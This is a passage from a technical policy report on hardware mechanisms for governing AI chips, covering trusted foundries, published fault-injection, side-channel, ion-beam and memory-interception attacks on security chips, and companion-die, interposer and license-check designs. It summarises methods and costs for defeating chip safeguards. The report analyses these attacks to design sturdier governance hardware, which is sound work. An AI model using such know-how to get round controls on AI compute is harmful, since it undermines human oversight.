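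IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits) addressed a harder case, in which the buyer has only a limited specification. The program aimed to determine what a digital, analog or mixed chip does without destroying it, and to predict its reliability from a few samples, according to DARPA's *IRIS* page. The University of Southern California planned to supply about ten test designs over three years, according to USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011). DARPA's page lists the program as complete but gives no detection rates. The program did produce a scanning optical microscope, which SRI International, a research institute, delivered to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *DARPA Technology Identifies Counterfeit Microelectronics* (2014). Achieving IRIS's original aim would be valuable for analog AI chips, because most Trojan detection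 methods apply only to digital circuits.

To combat counterfeits, SHIELD's teams developed a tiny chip, called a dielet, that companies could attach to a product to prove where it came from. A buyer would check it with a reader and an online database. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported near the end of the program that the dielet was 0.1 millimeters in size, had 100,000 transistors and cost less than one cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. Confirming that a dielet is genuine does not show that the chip beside it matches its design.

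IARPA's Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) program took a preventive approach. The USC Information Sciences Institute describes it as a strategy for making secure chips at advanced foreign factories through split manufacturing, in which a second foundry adds part of the wiring. The test chips in Perez and Pagliarini's survey suggest that the method is practical, but they do not show whether a foundry could guess the missing wires.

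### Vetting factories or measuring chips

Vetting restricted the Pentagon to a few companies, and by 2017 its only trusted source of advanced chips could not make chips below 32 nanometers. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the Pentagon was working on several technologies that would let it use any foundry for classified chips, and that it hoped to have access to leading-edge factories by 2019. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reported that another Defense Science Board task force, also in 2017, rejected a Pentagon-owned foundry as too expensive and called for a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust.

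Wilt and colleagues had already argued for measuring each design instead of relying on a supplier's record. An adversary might leave most designs alone because the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit, then alter the one that matters. They concluded that past good performance cannot establish trust, and that buyers have to use evidence measured only by trusted parties.

Supporters of vetting reply that measurement is not good enough. The NDIA presentation, which lists the program's outreach contractor among its contacts, calls existing tests for defective and counterfeit parts inadequate. The Department of Defense also warned in 2014 that conventional tests would not find a flaw deliberately hidden inside a chip. Vetting also helps protect secrets, because inspectors who can find an extra gate in the silicon still can't tell whether an employee copied a key.

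The case for measurement at mature nodes is stronger than it was in 2005. The board's claim that reverse engineering could not reliably find alterations no longer fits the results at 40 nanometers and above, at least for added or replaced gates. It still applies to some subtler changes, such as swaps between cells that look alike. Governance circuitry would need both measurement to check the circuits and vetting to protect the keys.

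One Pentagon project secured the masks instead of the whole factory. Department of Defense budget records describe a Secret-level production line at a commercial mask maker that can make masks down to 14 nanometers for use at ordinary foundries. A foundry that receives finished masks has less opportunity to alter the layout, though it could secretly order replacement masks.

The Pentagon has since adopted some measured assurance but still vets suppliers. In 2022 the NSA began publishing guidance for reprogrammable chips that sets three levels of assurance, with stronger precautions where a failure would do more harm. But custom military chips must still come from accredited suppliers, according to DMEA's current page. Under its latest contract, GlobalFoundries offers several levels of security, from its own protections to full accreditation.

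### Counterparts in Europe and China

Germany has concentrated on research, with its research ministry funding work on "trustworthy electronics", including methods for checking chips from foreign foundries. The sums are much smaller than in the United States, where DARPA announced a five-year, $1.5 billion plan for the chip industry in 2017, according to *Trustworthy Integrated Circuits* (Rama and Ayache, 2024).

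The closest European equivalent to accreditation is security certification under Common Criteria, an international standard used for the chips in passports and bank cards. Evaluators test the chip and audit the sites where companies design and make it. More than 30 countries, not including China, accept each other's certificates at basic levels. At the high levels used for passport and bank card chips, acceptance is mostly limited to a group of European countries, so even allies restrict how far they rely on each other's checks.

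China has its own list of "secure and reliable" processors for government computers, which a state testing center first published in December 2023. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that companies must submit their design documents and code, but the most important criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China. Like the United States, China thus treats control over production at home as a large part of what makes a chip trustworthy.

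### Whether a rival could rely on these programs

All these programs help a buyer decide which suppliers to trust, and the buyer's own government does the vetting. A state that regards that government as the threat would also have to trust governance circuitry. To a Chinese verifier, a foundry whose employees hold American security clearances might look less trustworthy than an ordinary commercial one. An American verifier would have the same concern about a foundry that the Chinese government had approved.

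Secrecy is another obstacle. DMEA expects trusted suppliers to protect chips from reverse engineering and vulnerability evaluation, but a rival's inspectors would need to do both. The Defense Science Board also advised keeping detection methods secret, since an adversary who knows them can alter a chip in ways those methods would miss. Rivals who agreed on a shared inspection method would give up that secrecy.

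The programs' measurements would transfer to an agreement between two states better than their vetting would. The states could agree on a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a number of planted changes. Each could then test its own laboratory before inspecting real chips, so neither would have to trust the other's results. They would still face some problems listed in Collins (2007), including how to determine whether all the chips on a wafer are identical.

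Some of the accreditation procedures could also be useful if both sides had access to them. For example, a documented chain of custody could help link an inspected sample to the rest of a shipment. Its value would depend on whether the rival could check the records against the factory's output.

### Small security dies from accredited foundries

Accredited foundries could make a small security die to go into each package, so that governments wouldn't have to vet every foundry that makes analog, photonic or neuromorphic chips. For scale, the SHIELD dielet has 2.5 times as many transistors as the 9,000-gate signature checker, though a full security die would also need a meter, protected memory for keys and defenses against its owner.

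Manufacturing capacity would not be a serious constraint. If each die measured one square millimeter at 65 nanometers, about 70 times the area of the signature checker, a 12-inch wafer would hold roughly 57,000 dies. Ten million dies would take about 200 wafers, even if one in ten dies were defective, and large factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month. A mask set at the 2017 price of $700,000 would add 7 cents to the cost of each die if spread over all ten million.

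Joining a trusted security die to an untrusted AI chip is harder. NDIA (2017) considered splitting military systems between trusted and untrusted chips, and warned that this exposes the connections between them to monitoring and attack. It suggested encrypting the connections and having trusted parts monitor the untrusted ones. The security die could sign challenges correctly while the AI chip ignored the die's instructions to slow down. The companies that package the dies and load their keys would also need vetting. The AI chipmaker could still sell versions without the security die.

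A rival state would also have to accept the die. If only American foundries could make it, Chinese buyers would have much the same concern that their regulator raised about Nvidia's H20. Each state could instead have its own accredited foundry make a die, with approval from both dies needed to lift the throttle, as in the two-foundry arrangement described earlier. National vetting would then be useful because neither side would have to trust the other's foundry to prevent false approvals, but each state could slow the other's chips.

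## How security chips have fared against the people who own them

An accredited foundry can make a security die exactly as designed, but its eventual owner may want to defeat it. Makers of game consoles, phones and payment cards have faced this problem for decades. Console makers, for example, want their machines to run only approved games, and some owners work hard to get around that restriction. The record of these products is the best available evidence of how long governance circuitry might last, although the owner of many AI chips could put much more effort into an attack than a console hobbyist could.

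### Ways to attack a working chip

Fault injection makes a running chip commit a useful error. Between two ticks of a chip's clock, signals have to pass through the logic and settle. The chip works correctly only while

t(V) < T

where T is the time between ticks and t(V) is the time the slowest signal needs at supply voltage V. Gates slow down at lower voltages, so a brief voltage drop, or glitch, can make a storage cell record the wrong value. In the running example, a processor might skip the instruction that rejects a forged license. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* explains that attackers can also disturb the clock or use electromagnetic pulses. A laser is more precise, because its light creates a small current in the transistors it hits.

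Side-channel attacks work because a chip's power draw depends on the data it processes. A single measurement is mostly noise, so the attacker records thousands or millions and checks which possible key fits them best. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/r², where r is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, so halving the signal quadruples the number required. Side channels threaten the key that signs challenges but not the license check, which holds no secret.

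Attackers can probe a chip's wires or rewire it with a focused ion beam, which is called circuit editing, but both methods require expensive equipment and work on one chip at a time. Some of the cheapest attacks instead target the wires that connect the chip to other parts.

### The record since 2021

**A microcontroller with a prize on it.** Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, released the RP2350 in August 2024. It is a microcontroller, a simple processor for controlling devices, and costs about a dollar. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the chip's permanent memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so it extended the deadline and doubled the prize. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four successful entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a team the company had hired:

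- Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to the memory that holds the security settings. The chip misread them and turned on its debugging functions.
- Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the startup code run unsigned software.
- Kévin Courdesses used a laser to make the chip check the signature on one piece of data and run another.
- The security company IOActive read stored bits with a focused ion beam.
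- Hextree used electromagnetic pulses, which did not set off the chip's glitch detectors.

The ion-beam attack matters for any chip that stores keys in antifuses, memory cells programmed by permanently breaking down a thin insulating layer. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) write that their results contradict vendors' years of claims that this kind of memory is highly secure. So far the attack reveals only whether at least one of two neighboring cells holds a 1.

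Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated both how well its glitch detectors worked and how much a laser attack would cost. Within a year it was selling a revised chip that fixed four of the five weaknesses by changing only the wiring layers, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. The antifuse weakness remains. Users of the original chip can block two of the attacks by changing settings, but the owner of a governed AI chip might prefer to leave such weaknesses in place.

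**AMD's security processor.** Many AMD processors contain a small security processor that serves as the root of trust. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes an attack that uses voltage glitches to make the security processor's permanent startup code accept an attacker's key in place of AMD's. The attack needed about $42 of parts and worked on all three generations of server processor that then supported AMD's encrypted virtual machines. After setup, it took 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the processor. It revealed the keys the processors use to sign attestations.

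AMD had designed its newest attestation keys to limit the damage from a theft. In simplified form, the chip derives the key for firmware version v by applying a one-way function 255 − v times to a secret. Anyone with the key for version 10 can compute the key for version 9 but not for version 11, so a thief who exploits flawed firmware cannot impersonate a chip with repaired firmware. But the glitch gave the attackers the secret itself, from which they could compute the key for every version.

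The same weakness affects AMD's version of the trusted platform module (TPM), which stores a computer's keys and reports what software the computer started. Windows 11 requires a TPM. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) extracted a secret unique to each processor, using about $195 of equipment and two to three hours of access. They could then decrypt the TPM's contents by reading an ordinary memory chip on the circuit board, without glitching the processor again. Other TPMs are separate chips with better physical protection, but researchers have intercepted data on the wires between such a chip and the main processor.

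**Attacks on server memory.** Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use a cloud server without trusting its operator. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and signs an attestation that the protection is on. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always had the same encrypted form, so they could recognize repeated values and work out a signing key. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put such a setup at about $170,000.

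The attack also requires control of the operating system, which a server's owner has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that two attacks from the previous month, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only with the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works with DDR5. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering instead of making it impossible, but KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, says an attacker can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

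One stolen Intel key let Chuang and colleagues sign false attestations for any processor. They also ran AI programs without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. An owner could likewise pass off an ungoverned chip as governed by presenting a governed chip's attestation.

Intel said that a microcode update could not repair the memory encryption. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside what the product is designed to stop, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. This is defensible for a product that relies on the data center for physical security, but governance circuitry has to withstand physical attacks by the data center's operator.

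Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013 with a 28-nanometer main chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that no one successfully attacked the console's permanent startup code until 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen combined two voltage glitches. Each glitch worked about 1 percent of the time, so both worked about once in 10,000 attempts, and finding the right timing took millions of trials. Microsoft had kept the startup code small, reviewed it heavily and added random delays to make glitches hard to time. The attack affects only the original console, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use.

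In June 2026, researchers published an attack on the permanent startup code in Apple's A12 and A13 phone chips. The attack takes less than two seconds over a USB cable and uses a circuit board built around an RP2350, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). The same month, Espressif acknowledged in its *Security Advisory Concerning AES Key Recovery Using Voltage Fault Injection on ESP32-S3* (2026) that glitches could expose keys in one of its microcontrollers.

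Dedicated security chips required more expensive equipment. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes a $250,000 laser setup that defeated a cryptocurrency storage card built around a Samsung security chip. Donjon is the research laboratory of Ledger, which sells a competing product. Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes using a laser to run unauthorized firmware on another security chip. The chip's maker, Tropic Square, says the attack succeeded less than two months after the audit began, but that the hardware protecting the stored secrets held.

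| Device | Process node | Attack | Equipment cost | Time from launch to publication | Fix for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2350 microcontroller | 40 nm | Voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults, ion beam | Not given | 5 months | Partial, through settings |
| AMD security processor, servers | 14 nm in the first generation | Voltage fault | $42 | 4 years for the first generation, under 1 for the third | None reported |
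| AMD firmware TPM | 7 nm in the laptop tested | Voltage fault | $195 | 2 years for that laptop chip | None reported |
| Intel and AMD confidential computing | Attack is outside the chip | Memory interception | Under $1,000 | 1 to 2 years for the newest chips | No |
| Xbox One | 28 nm | Two voltage faults | Not given | 12 years | No |
| Apple A12 and A13 | 7 nm | Flaw in startup code | Not given | 7 to 8 years | No |
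| Tangem card | Not given | Laser fault | $250,000 | Not given | No |
| TROPIC01 | Not given | Laser fault | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Most of these weaknesses are in circuits or permanent code, which no update can change. Baker and colleagues note that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced, which would cost a data center far more than replacing a one-dollar microcontroller would cost its owner.

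### Whether older nodes are easier to attack

Nobody appears to have published a study that attacks the same security circuit at several process nodes, so the evidence is indirect. The larger features on mature-node chips seem to help some attackers. By a rough calculation, a laser spot one micrometer wide covers less than one simple gate at 65 nanometers, about two at 28 and about 20 at 7, so an attacker can target a particular gate more easily on an older chip. Circuit editing is also easier on older chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that features on the most advanced chips, below about 7 nanometers, are too small for the most common ion-beam tools, but a 28-nanometer chip lacks that protection.

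Voltage glitches depend much less on feature size. The attack on AMD's security processor worked on a 14-nanometer server chip and a 7-nanometer laptop chip. Memory interception does not depend on feature size, because the attacker never touches the silicon.

The table also doesn't show chips on newer nodes lasting longer. The Xbox One's 28-nanometer chip lasted longest, while AMD's third-generation server processors, whose main cores are at 7 nanometers, fell to a $42 attack within a year of launch. The comparison is rough because the attackers' motives differed. Raspberry Pi paid people to attack its chip, while Microsoft gave Xbox owners less reason to try by letting them run their own programs in a developer mode. Still, chips at similar nodes lasted such different lengths of time that design quality probably matters more than the node, at least against glitch attacks. Designers of mature-node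 governance circuitry should assume that a well-equipped owner can probe or edit the circuits of any single chip.

### One chip or a hundred thousand

Breaking one AI chip gives its owner very little computing power. The cost of breaking N chips is

C = F + N × c

where F is the one-time cost of developing the attack and buying equipment, and c is the cost of repeating it on each chip. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 for the first chip. The cost for 100,000 chips depends on which part of the work the attacker has to repeat:

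| What the attacker has to repeat | Cost for one chip | Cost for 100,000 chips | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $1,000 | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Only the labor | $1,125 | $12.6 million | $126 |
| Nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 cent |

The middle row assumes reusable $1,000 kits, labor at $50 an hour, and 2.5 hours of work per chip, about the time Jacob and colleagues needed. A hundred technicians with a kit each would finish in about 15 months, though an operation of that size would be harder to hide than to pay for.

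Even an attack cost of $100 million might not deter the owner of 100,000 AI accelerators priced at $10,000 each, since it would add only 10 percent to their cost. It would be a much stronger deterrent for the owner of the same number of $300 mature-node chips, because the attack would cost more than three times as much as the chips. The owner would also need many more of the cheaper chips to get the same computing power.

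**Flaws shared by every chip** are the most dangerous, because the attacker has to develop the attack only once. The Apple attack works on every A12 and A13. Jacob and colleagues mention a similar flaw, which AMD could not repair, in the permanent startup code of its earliest Ryzen-era security processors. A shared secret is equally risky. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that if the leaked startup keys are genuine, Sony can replace them only in newly made consoles.

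Even the license check depends on one shared secret, the provider's private key, although that key never enters the chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a license.

A single **stolen attestation key** can be used to sign for any number of machines if the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine processor. Chuang and colleagues say some services have started to accept only listed processors in secure locations. A governance agreement could similarly register every AI chip and require a separate response from each. To move 100,000 chips secretly, an owner would then have to steal 100,000 keys.

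Some attacks also have to be repeated whenever a chip restarts. Repeating them would bother a console owner, but a data center operator who runs chips for months at a time could easily accept a 46-minute startup.

### Countermeasures and their cost

The first row of the table refers to the signature checker at 65 nanometers.

| Countermeasure | Protects against | Cost | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
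| Second copy of the signature check | A single fault | 9,000 gates, or 0.014 mm² | Two well-aimed faults |
| Voltage-glitch detector | Voltage faults | A small analog circuit | Misses some glitches, and laser and electromagnetic faults |
| Metal shield on top | Probing from the front | Much of one wiring layer | Lasers can enter from the back |
| Splitting secrets into random parts | Side channels | Often two to four times the area of an encryption circuit | Needs a good source of random numbers |
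| Storing each bit as an opposite pair | The ion-beam attack on antifuses | Twice as many memory cells | Circuit editing might separate the pair |
| Many separate license checks | Faults and circuit editing | About 40,000 transistors each | One flaw could affect them all |

For a single license check, most of these overheads are small even on a mature-node chip. Anticipating the attack is harder. Hériveaux (2020), in *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, studied a chip with glitch sensors, a metal shield and an internal clock, but no protection against lasers. *Defeating A Secure Element With Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (2021) examined its successor. The circuit looked identical, and the researchers suspected that the manufacturer had changed only the firmware. Abdellatif and Hériveaux used two laser faults on a security chip from another manufacturer because it resisted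 single ones.

Requiring more faults does slow an attacker down. The slowest AMD attack made an attempt about every 3.6 seconds. If each necessary fault works 1 percent of the time, as on the Xbox One, an attack at that pace would take on average:

- 10 hours with two faults
- 42 days with three
- 11 years with four

This assumes the faults are independent. If a single voltage drop can disturb several checks at once, adding copies helps much less. Petrie therefore suggests giving each check its own random timing. Buhren and Krachenfels point to an Nvidia patent for detectors that monitor the voltage in other parts of a chip, but warn that any given detector may miss some harmful glitches.

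Petrie's own design uses far more repetition, with thousands of license checks spread across the chip. Each controls a small but essential function, such as routing data, so the owner would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. On Nvidia's H100, 10,000 checks would use about 0.5 percent of the transistors. On a mature-node chip with 100 million transistors, they would need four times as many transistors as the whole chip has. A hundred checks would be practical, at 4 percent, but the owner would have far fewer to disable. Very large mature-node chips could fit more. IBM's 28-nanometer TrueNorth has 5.4 billion transistors, so 1,000 checks would add less than 1 percent.

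Analog and photonic chips may also have less digital logic for these checks to control. A design that protected only the digital parts could leave a path around the checks, and Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure every path passes through several of them.

### Chips that have held up

Phones offer the most encouraging record. A jailbreak lets owners run software that the manufacturer has not approved. For years hobbyists released one for almost every new iPhone, but jailbreaks for recent models have become rare. Apple's A12 chip came out in 2018, and nearly eight years passed before anyone published an attack on its permanent startup code. An AI chip might be competitive for only about five years, so protection that lasted as long as the A12's or the Xbox One's could be good enough.

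In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a side-channel attack on its new encryption software, which splits secret values into random parts and shuffles the order of operations. When no one had won after almost six months, the company turned off the shuffling to make the task easier, and it later extended the deadline to October 31, 2026, according to its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. In its own tests, the company could tell a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but could not narrow down an ordinary key much.

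Designers can also look for weaknesses before manufacturing. *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a method the institute developed with Graz University of Technology to analyze a processor together with its startup code. The institute calls the result the first demonstration that such a combination is robust against fault injection. Such a proof covers only the faults in its model, so designers would still need to test the finished chip.

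Published cases probably make security chips look weaker than they are, because researchers present their successful attacks at conferences but seldom write about months of failed attempts. Billions of bank cards and phones contain security chips that have never appeared in a paper, though some of these chips may never have faced a serious attack.

Some failures also stay secret. Companies that unlock phones for the police keep their methods private, because a manufacturer would fix any weakness it learned about. A government that could defeat another country's governance circuitry would have the same reason to stay quiet. Unclaimed prizes are weak evidence that a chip is secure, since $20,000 is a small sum to someone who could run 100,000 AI chips without a license.

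## Designs that put governance functions on a separate trusted die

Attacking a dedicated security chip has usually required more expensive equipment than attacking the security circuits inside a larger processor. Governance circuitry could likewise be put on a separate small piece of silicon, called a companion die, in the same package as the AI chip. The companion die would hold the keys and check licenses. A trusted foundry would make it, while any foundry could make the AI die.

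*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a detailed design of this kind, in which a "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and a sealed enclosure protects both from tampering. The design is for leading data-center chips, but one argument for it also applies to mature-node chips from unvetted foundries. A small processor is much easier to audit than a whole AI chip, and its developers can publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

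### From the foundry to the first license

Nobody appears to have built a companion die for an analog, photonic or neuromorphic AI chip. Based on existing proposals, the running example might work as follows:

1. A trusted foundry makes companion dies that contain the signature checker, the meter and a noise source. The license provider's public key is part of the wiring, so nobody can load a different one later. Another foundry makes the AI dies.
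2. An assembler joins one die of each kind in a package. The companion generates its own secret key and records something that identifies its AI die, such as a fingerprint based on manufacturing variations. A registrar lists the pair, and the companion blows a fuse that prevents anyone from pairing it again.
3. At every start-up, the companion challenges the AI die and compares the answer with its record. The computing allowance starts at zero.
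4. The companion generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner forwards to the license provider. The provider signs a license that is valid only for that number. The companion checks the signature and increases the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the companion withholds something the AI die needs.

The random number, from a design by Petrie, replaces the rising license numbers described earlier. The companion does not have to store old licenses, because even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25. However, the allowance is lost when the power goes off, so the owner needs a new license after every restart.

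The meter should count something the companion can observe directly, such as bytes passing through it. If the meter relied on the AI die's own count of operations, a Trojan in that die could lower the count.

Checking a license on a separate die every few hours should not slow the AI chip noticeably. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) simulated the delays from moving security checks to a separate die and concluded that frequent checks should stay on the main chip, while rare ones could move. In the paper's cost model, a chiplet design became cheaper than a single chip once a company sold more than six versions of a product. The paper's security cost comparison is between 65-nanometer security dies and 7-nanometer logic, so the savings would probably be smaller for an AI chip that already uses a cheap process.

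### The binding problem

Suppose the companion die answers challenges and checks licenses, but the AI die can compute without it. The owner could then cut the wires between them or attach the companion to a different chip, and the companion would still sign correctly. Petrie and Aarne warn that add-on hardware may be easier to separate from an AI chip than circuits built into it.

Ordinary servers already have this problem when their TPM is a separate chip. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from an industry standards body, describes an attacker who puts a device on the wires between the processor and the TPM. The device sends the true record of the startup software to a second TPM and a false record to the genuine one, which then signs the false record.

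The proposed fix gives the main processor its own root of trust. The processor opens an encrypted session with the TPM and records that TPM's identity, so a remote verifier can check that the two chips belong together. The draft does not cover attackers who open either chip's package.

For a companion die, the same fix would put a second secret key in the AI die, which is made by the untrusted foundry. This would help against an owner who swaps dies, but a foundry or chipmaker with a copy of the key could build a device that impersonates the AI die. The fix would also take up space. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cyber Threats Multiply With Commercial Chiplets* notes that a root of trust uses significant area and power, which is a problem for small chiplets.

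Petrie and Aarne instead suggest putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. They call this arrangement an interlock. The processor can treat the AI chip as a black box, and removing the processor cuts the chip off. The guarantee processors also encrypt the traffic between packages, so a chip without one could not join a governed cluster, though it could still work with other ungoverned chips.

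Encrypting fast links takes a lot of computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's links to neighboring chips would take about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11 percent. The AES-256 cipher encrypts 16 bytes in 14 rounds, so a circuit on a 65-nanometer companion that performs one round per clock tick at 200 megahertz would encrypt about 230 megabytes per second. Even a modest link of one gigabyte per second would need five of these circuits.

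A sealed enclosure could make the dies harder to separate. In one version, the secret key comes from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls, so breaking the mesh destroys the key. In another, sensors detect a break-in and capacitors send a damaging voltage through the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they do not know how much this would cost per device.

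Cooling is a major difficulty for enclosures around leading AI chips, since Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Some neuromorphic chips would be much easier to seal, such as the 960 in Darwin Monkey, which draw about 2 watts each.

### What the companion die could withhold

A stronger design would make the AI die depend on the companion die for a function that is hard to replace. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the options for analog and photonic chips. The ratings below are rough judgments about an owner who can open the package but lacks the design files.

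| Function on the companion | What the owner would need instead | Difficulty for the owner | Cost of moving it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | An ordinary oscillator | Very low | Small |
| Power | Ordinary voltage regulators | Low | The companion must control the AI die's full current |
| Calibration data | New measurements of the chip | Low for simple analog arrays, higher for photonic circuits | Small |
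| Control logic | A programmed logic chip or a new control die | Moderate, or high for large photonic chips | A larger trusted die |
| Data converters | A new die with many converters | High | A much larger trusted die, more noise and power use |

**Clock and power** are poor choices because standard parts can supply both. The owner has to reach the right connections and find the correct frequency and voltages, but does not need to understand the AI chip. Withholding a photonic chip's laser light has the same weakness, since suitable lasers can be bought.

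**Calibration data** corrects for the small differences between analog components. In the simplest case, each output of an analog array follows

measured value = g × correct value + b

where g and b differ from output to output. Two known inputs are enough to calculate both numbers, although the owner would repeat the measurement to average out noise. A chip with 1,000 outputs has only 2,000 such numbers, so someone with free access to its inputs and outputs could recover them quickly. Photonic circuits are harder to calibrate because adjusting one component can change the light that reaches many others.

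Petrie and Aarne consider withholding an accelerator's "tuned coefficients" or firmware. They point out that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every chip, and that a single rogue employee could leak it. Chip-specific calibration values avoid this problem, but the procedure for measuring them is the same for every chip and could also leak.

**Control logic** tells the AI die when to load weights, apply inputs and read outputs. For a small analog chip, the owner might record the signals between the two dies and program a reprogrammable logic chip to reproduce them. This is much harder for a large photonic chip, because its control circuits also have to keep many optical components stable.

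**Data converters** would be the hardest to replace. An analog array with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs could need up to 2,000 of them, though designers often share converters between outputs. Off-the-shelf converter chips usually have only a few channels each, so the owner would probably have to order a custom die, which would stop a small company but not a government. At 65 nanometers, the die's masks would add about $7 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips, not counting the design work.

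For an analog chip, moving the converters also hurts performance, since every analog signal that leaves the die picks up noise and uses more power. The companion die would also have to be larger. If each converter took up 0.01 square millimeters, 1,000 would cover 10 square millimeters, ten times the area assumed earlier for a security die.

Photonic processors such as PACE avoid most of these costs because their electronics are already on a separate control chip. A trusted foundry could make that chip with the license check inside, so the package would not need an extra die. However, the verifier would have to audit the whole control chip, including the parts unrelated to governance.

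None of these choices would stop a dishonest chipmaker from ordering a companion die with no license check, which would cost roughly as much as designing and making masks for one small chip.

### Interposers that check the traffic

Some researchers put the security functions in the interposer beneath the chiplets. The 2026 review *2.5D Root of Trust* argues that a separate security chiplet is not enough, because it can check only the messages that reach it and an untrusted foundry might compromise it. Using a trusted foundry removes the second objection, but the chiplet still can't check messages that bypass it. An interposer that carries all the traffic between chiplets can check every message.

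Interposers often use 65- or 90-nanometer processes, which suits older trusted factories. In a 2020 design by Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, also titled *2.5D Root of Trust*, monitors in the interposer compare each memory request with a list of permitted addresses and block the rest. The interposer also attaches the sender's identity to each message, so one chiplet cannot pose as another.

Nabeel and colleagues laid out a system with 64 small processor cores, using 65-nanometer chiplets on a 90-nanometer interposer. The security features increased power use by 13 percent and logic area by 9 percent, and lengthened the slowest signal path by 1 percent. Each doubling of the number of rules per monitor roughly doubled most of these overheads. A later version described in the 2026 review also checks the messages that keep the cores' copies of shared data consistent, and slows programs by about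 4 percent on average.

These monitors control memory access and do not enforce licenses. But an interposer that carries all of the AI die's data could also block that data when a license expires.

The owner or chipmaker might replace the interposer with one that has only wires, which is far simpler to make than a chip with logic. The 2026 review describes a layout that was designed to save silicon and power but also makes this replacement harder. It moves the network routers and voltage regulators from the chiplets to the interposer, so the chiplets could not work on wires alone.

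An interposer usually has to be at least as large as the dies on top of it. As with split manufacturing, a trusted foundry with the capacity to make interposers might do better to make the whole chip, unless the AI die needs a special process for photonics or analog memory. Nabeel and colleagues suggest putting the logic in a small silicon bridge instead of a full-size interposer.

### Many license checks on the AI die

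Petrie's 2025 design, described earlier, spreads thousands of license-checking blocks across the AI die instead of using a companion die. Each block has its own random-number generator and signature checker.

A mature-node chip with 100 million transistors cannot fit 10,000 blocks, which would need 400 million transistors. Ten blocks would use only 0.4 percent of the chip's transistors.

With so few blocks, the owner is much more likely to succeed in editing the circuits. If each edit has probability p of working without damaging the chip, then k edits all work with probability p^k. For p = 0.99, the chance is 90 percent with ten edits, 37 percent with 100, and 0.004 percent with 1,000. Ten blocks would do little to protect a single chip, but they would still make it expensive to unlock many. At one hour per edit, unlocking 100,000 chips would take a million machine-hours, or 100 machines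 running for more than a year.

A handful of blocks would also have less variety. Petrie recommends mixing blocks that use different cryptographic methods, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. With ten blocks, a flaw in one method might disable several, leaving fewer to cover every path data can take through the chip.

The foundry makes all of the thousands of blocks and could apply the same change to every copy, so having many blocks does not protect the chip from its foundry. Petrie relies on inspectors to catch such a change by taking apart a sample of the finished chips. The blocks are therefore most useful against an owner, while a companion die reduces the need to trust the AI chip's foundry. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to harden physically than blocks spread across a chip, but creates a single point of failure.

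A mature-node chip could combine the two approaches. The companion would check the license signature, then send short-lived codes to many small locks on the AI die. Each lock could use a compact cipher of about 2,000 logic gates, or 8,000 transistors, instead of a full signature checker. A hundred locks would take up 0.8 percent of a 100-million-transistor chip, not counting storage for their keys. But each lock would need a secret key, which the foundry or a skilled owner might be able to read.

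### Who joins the dies

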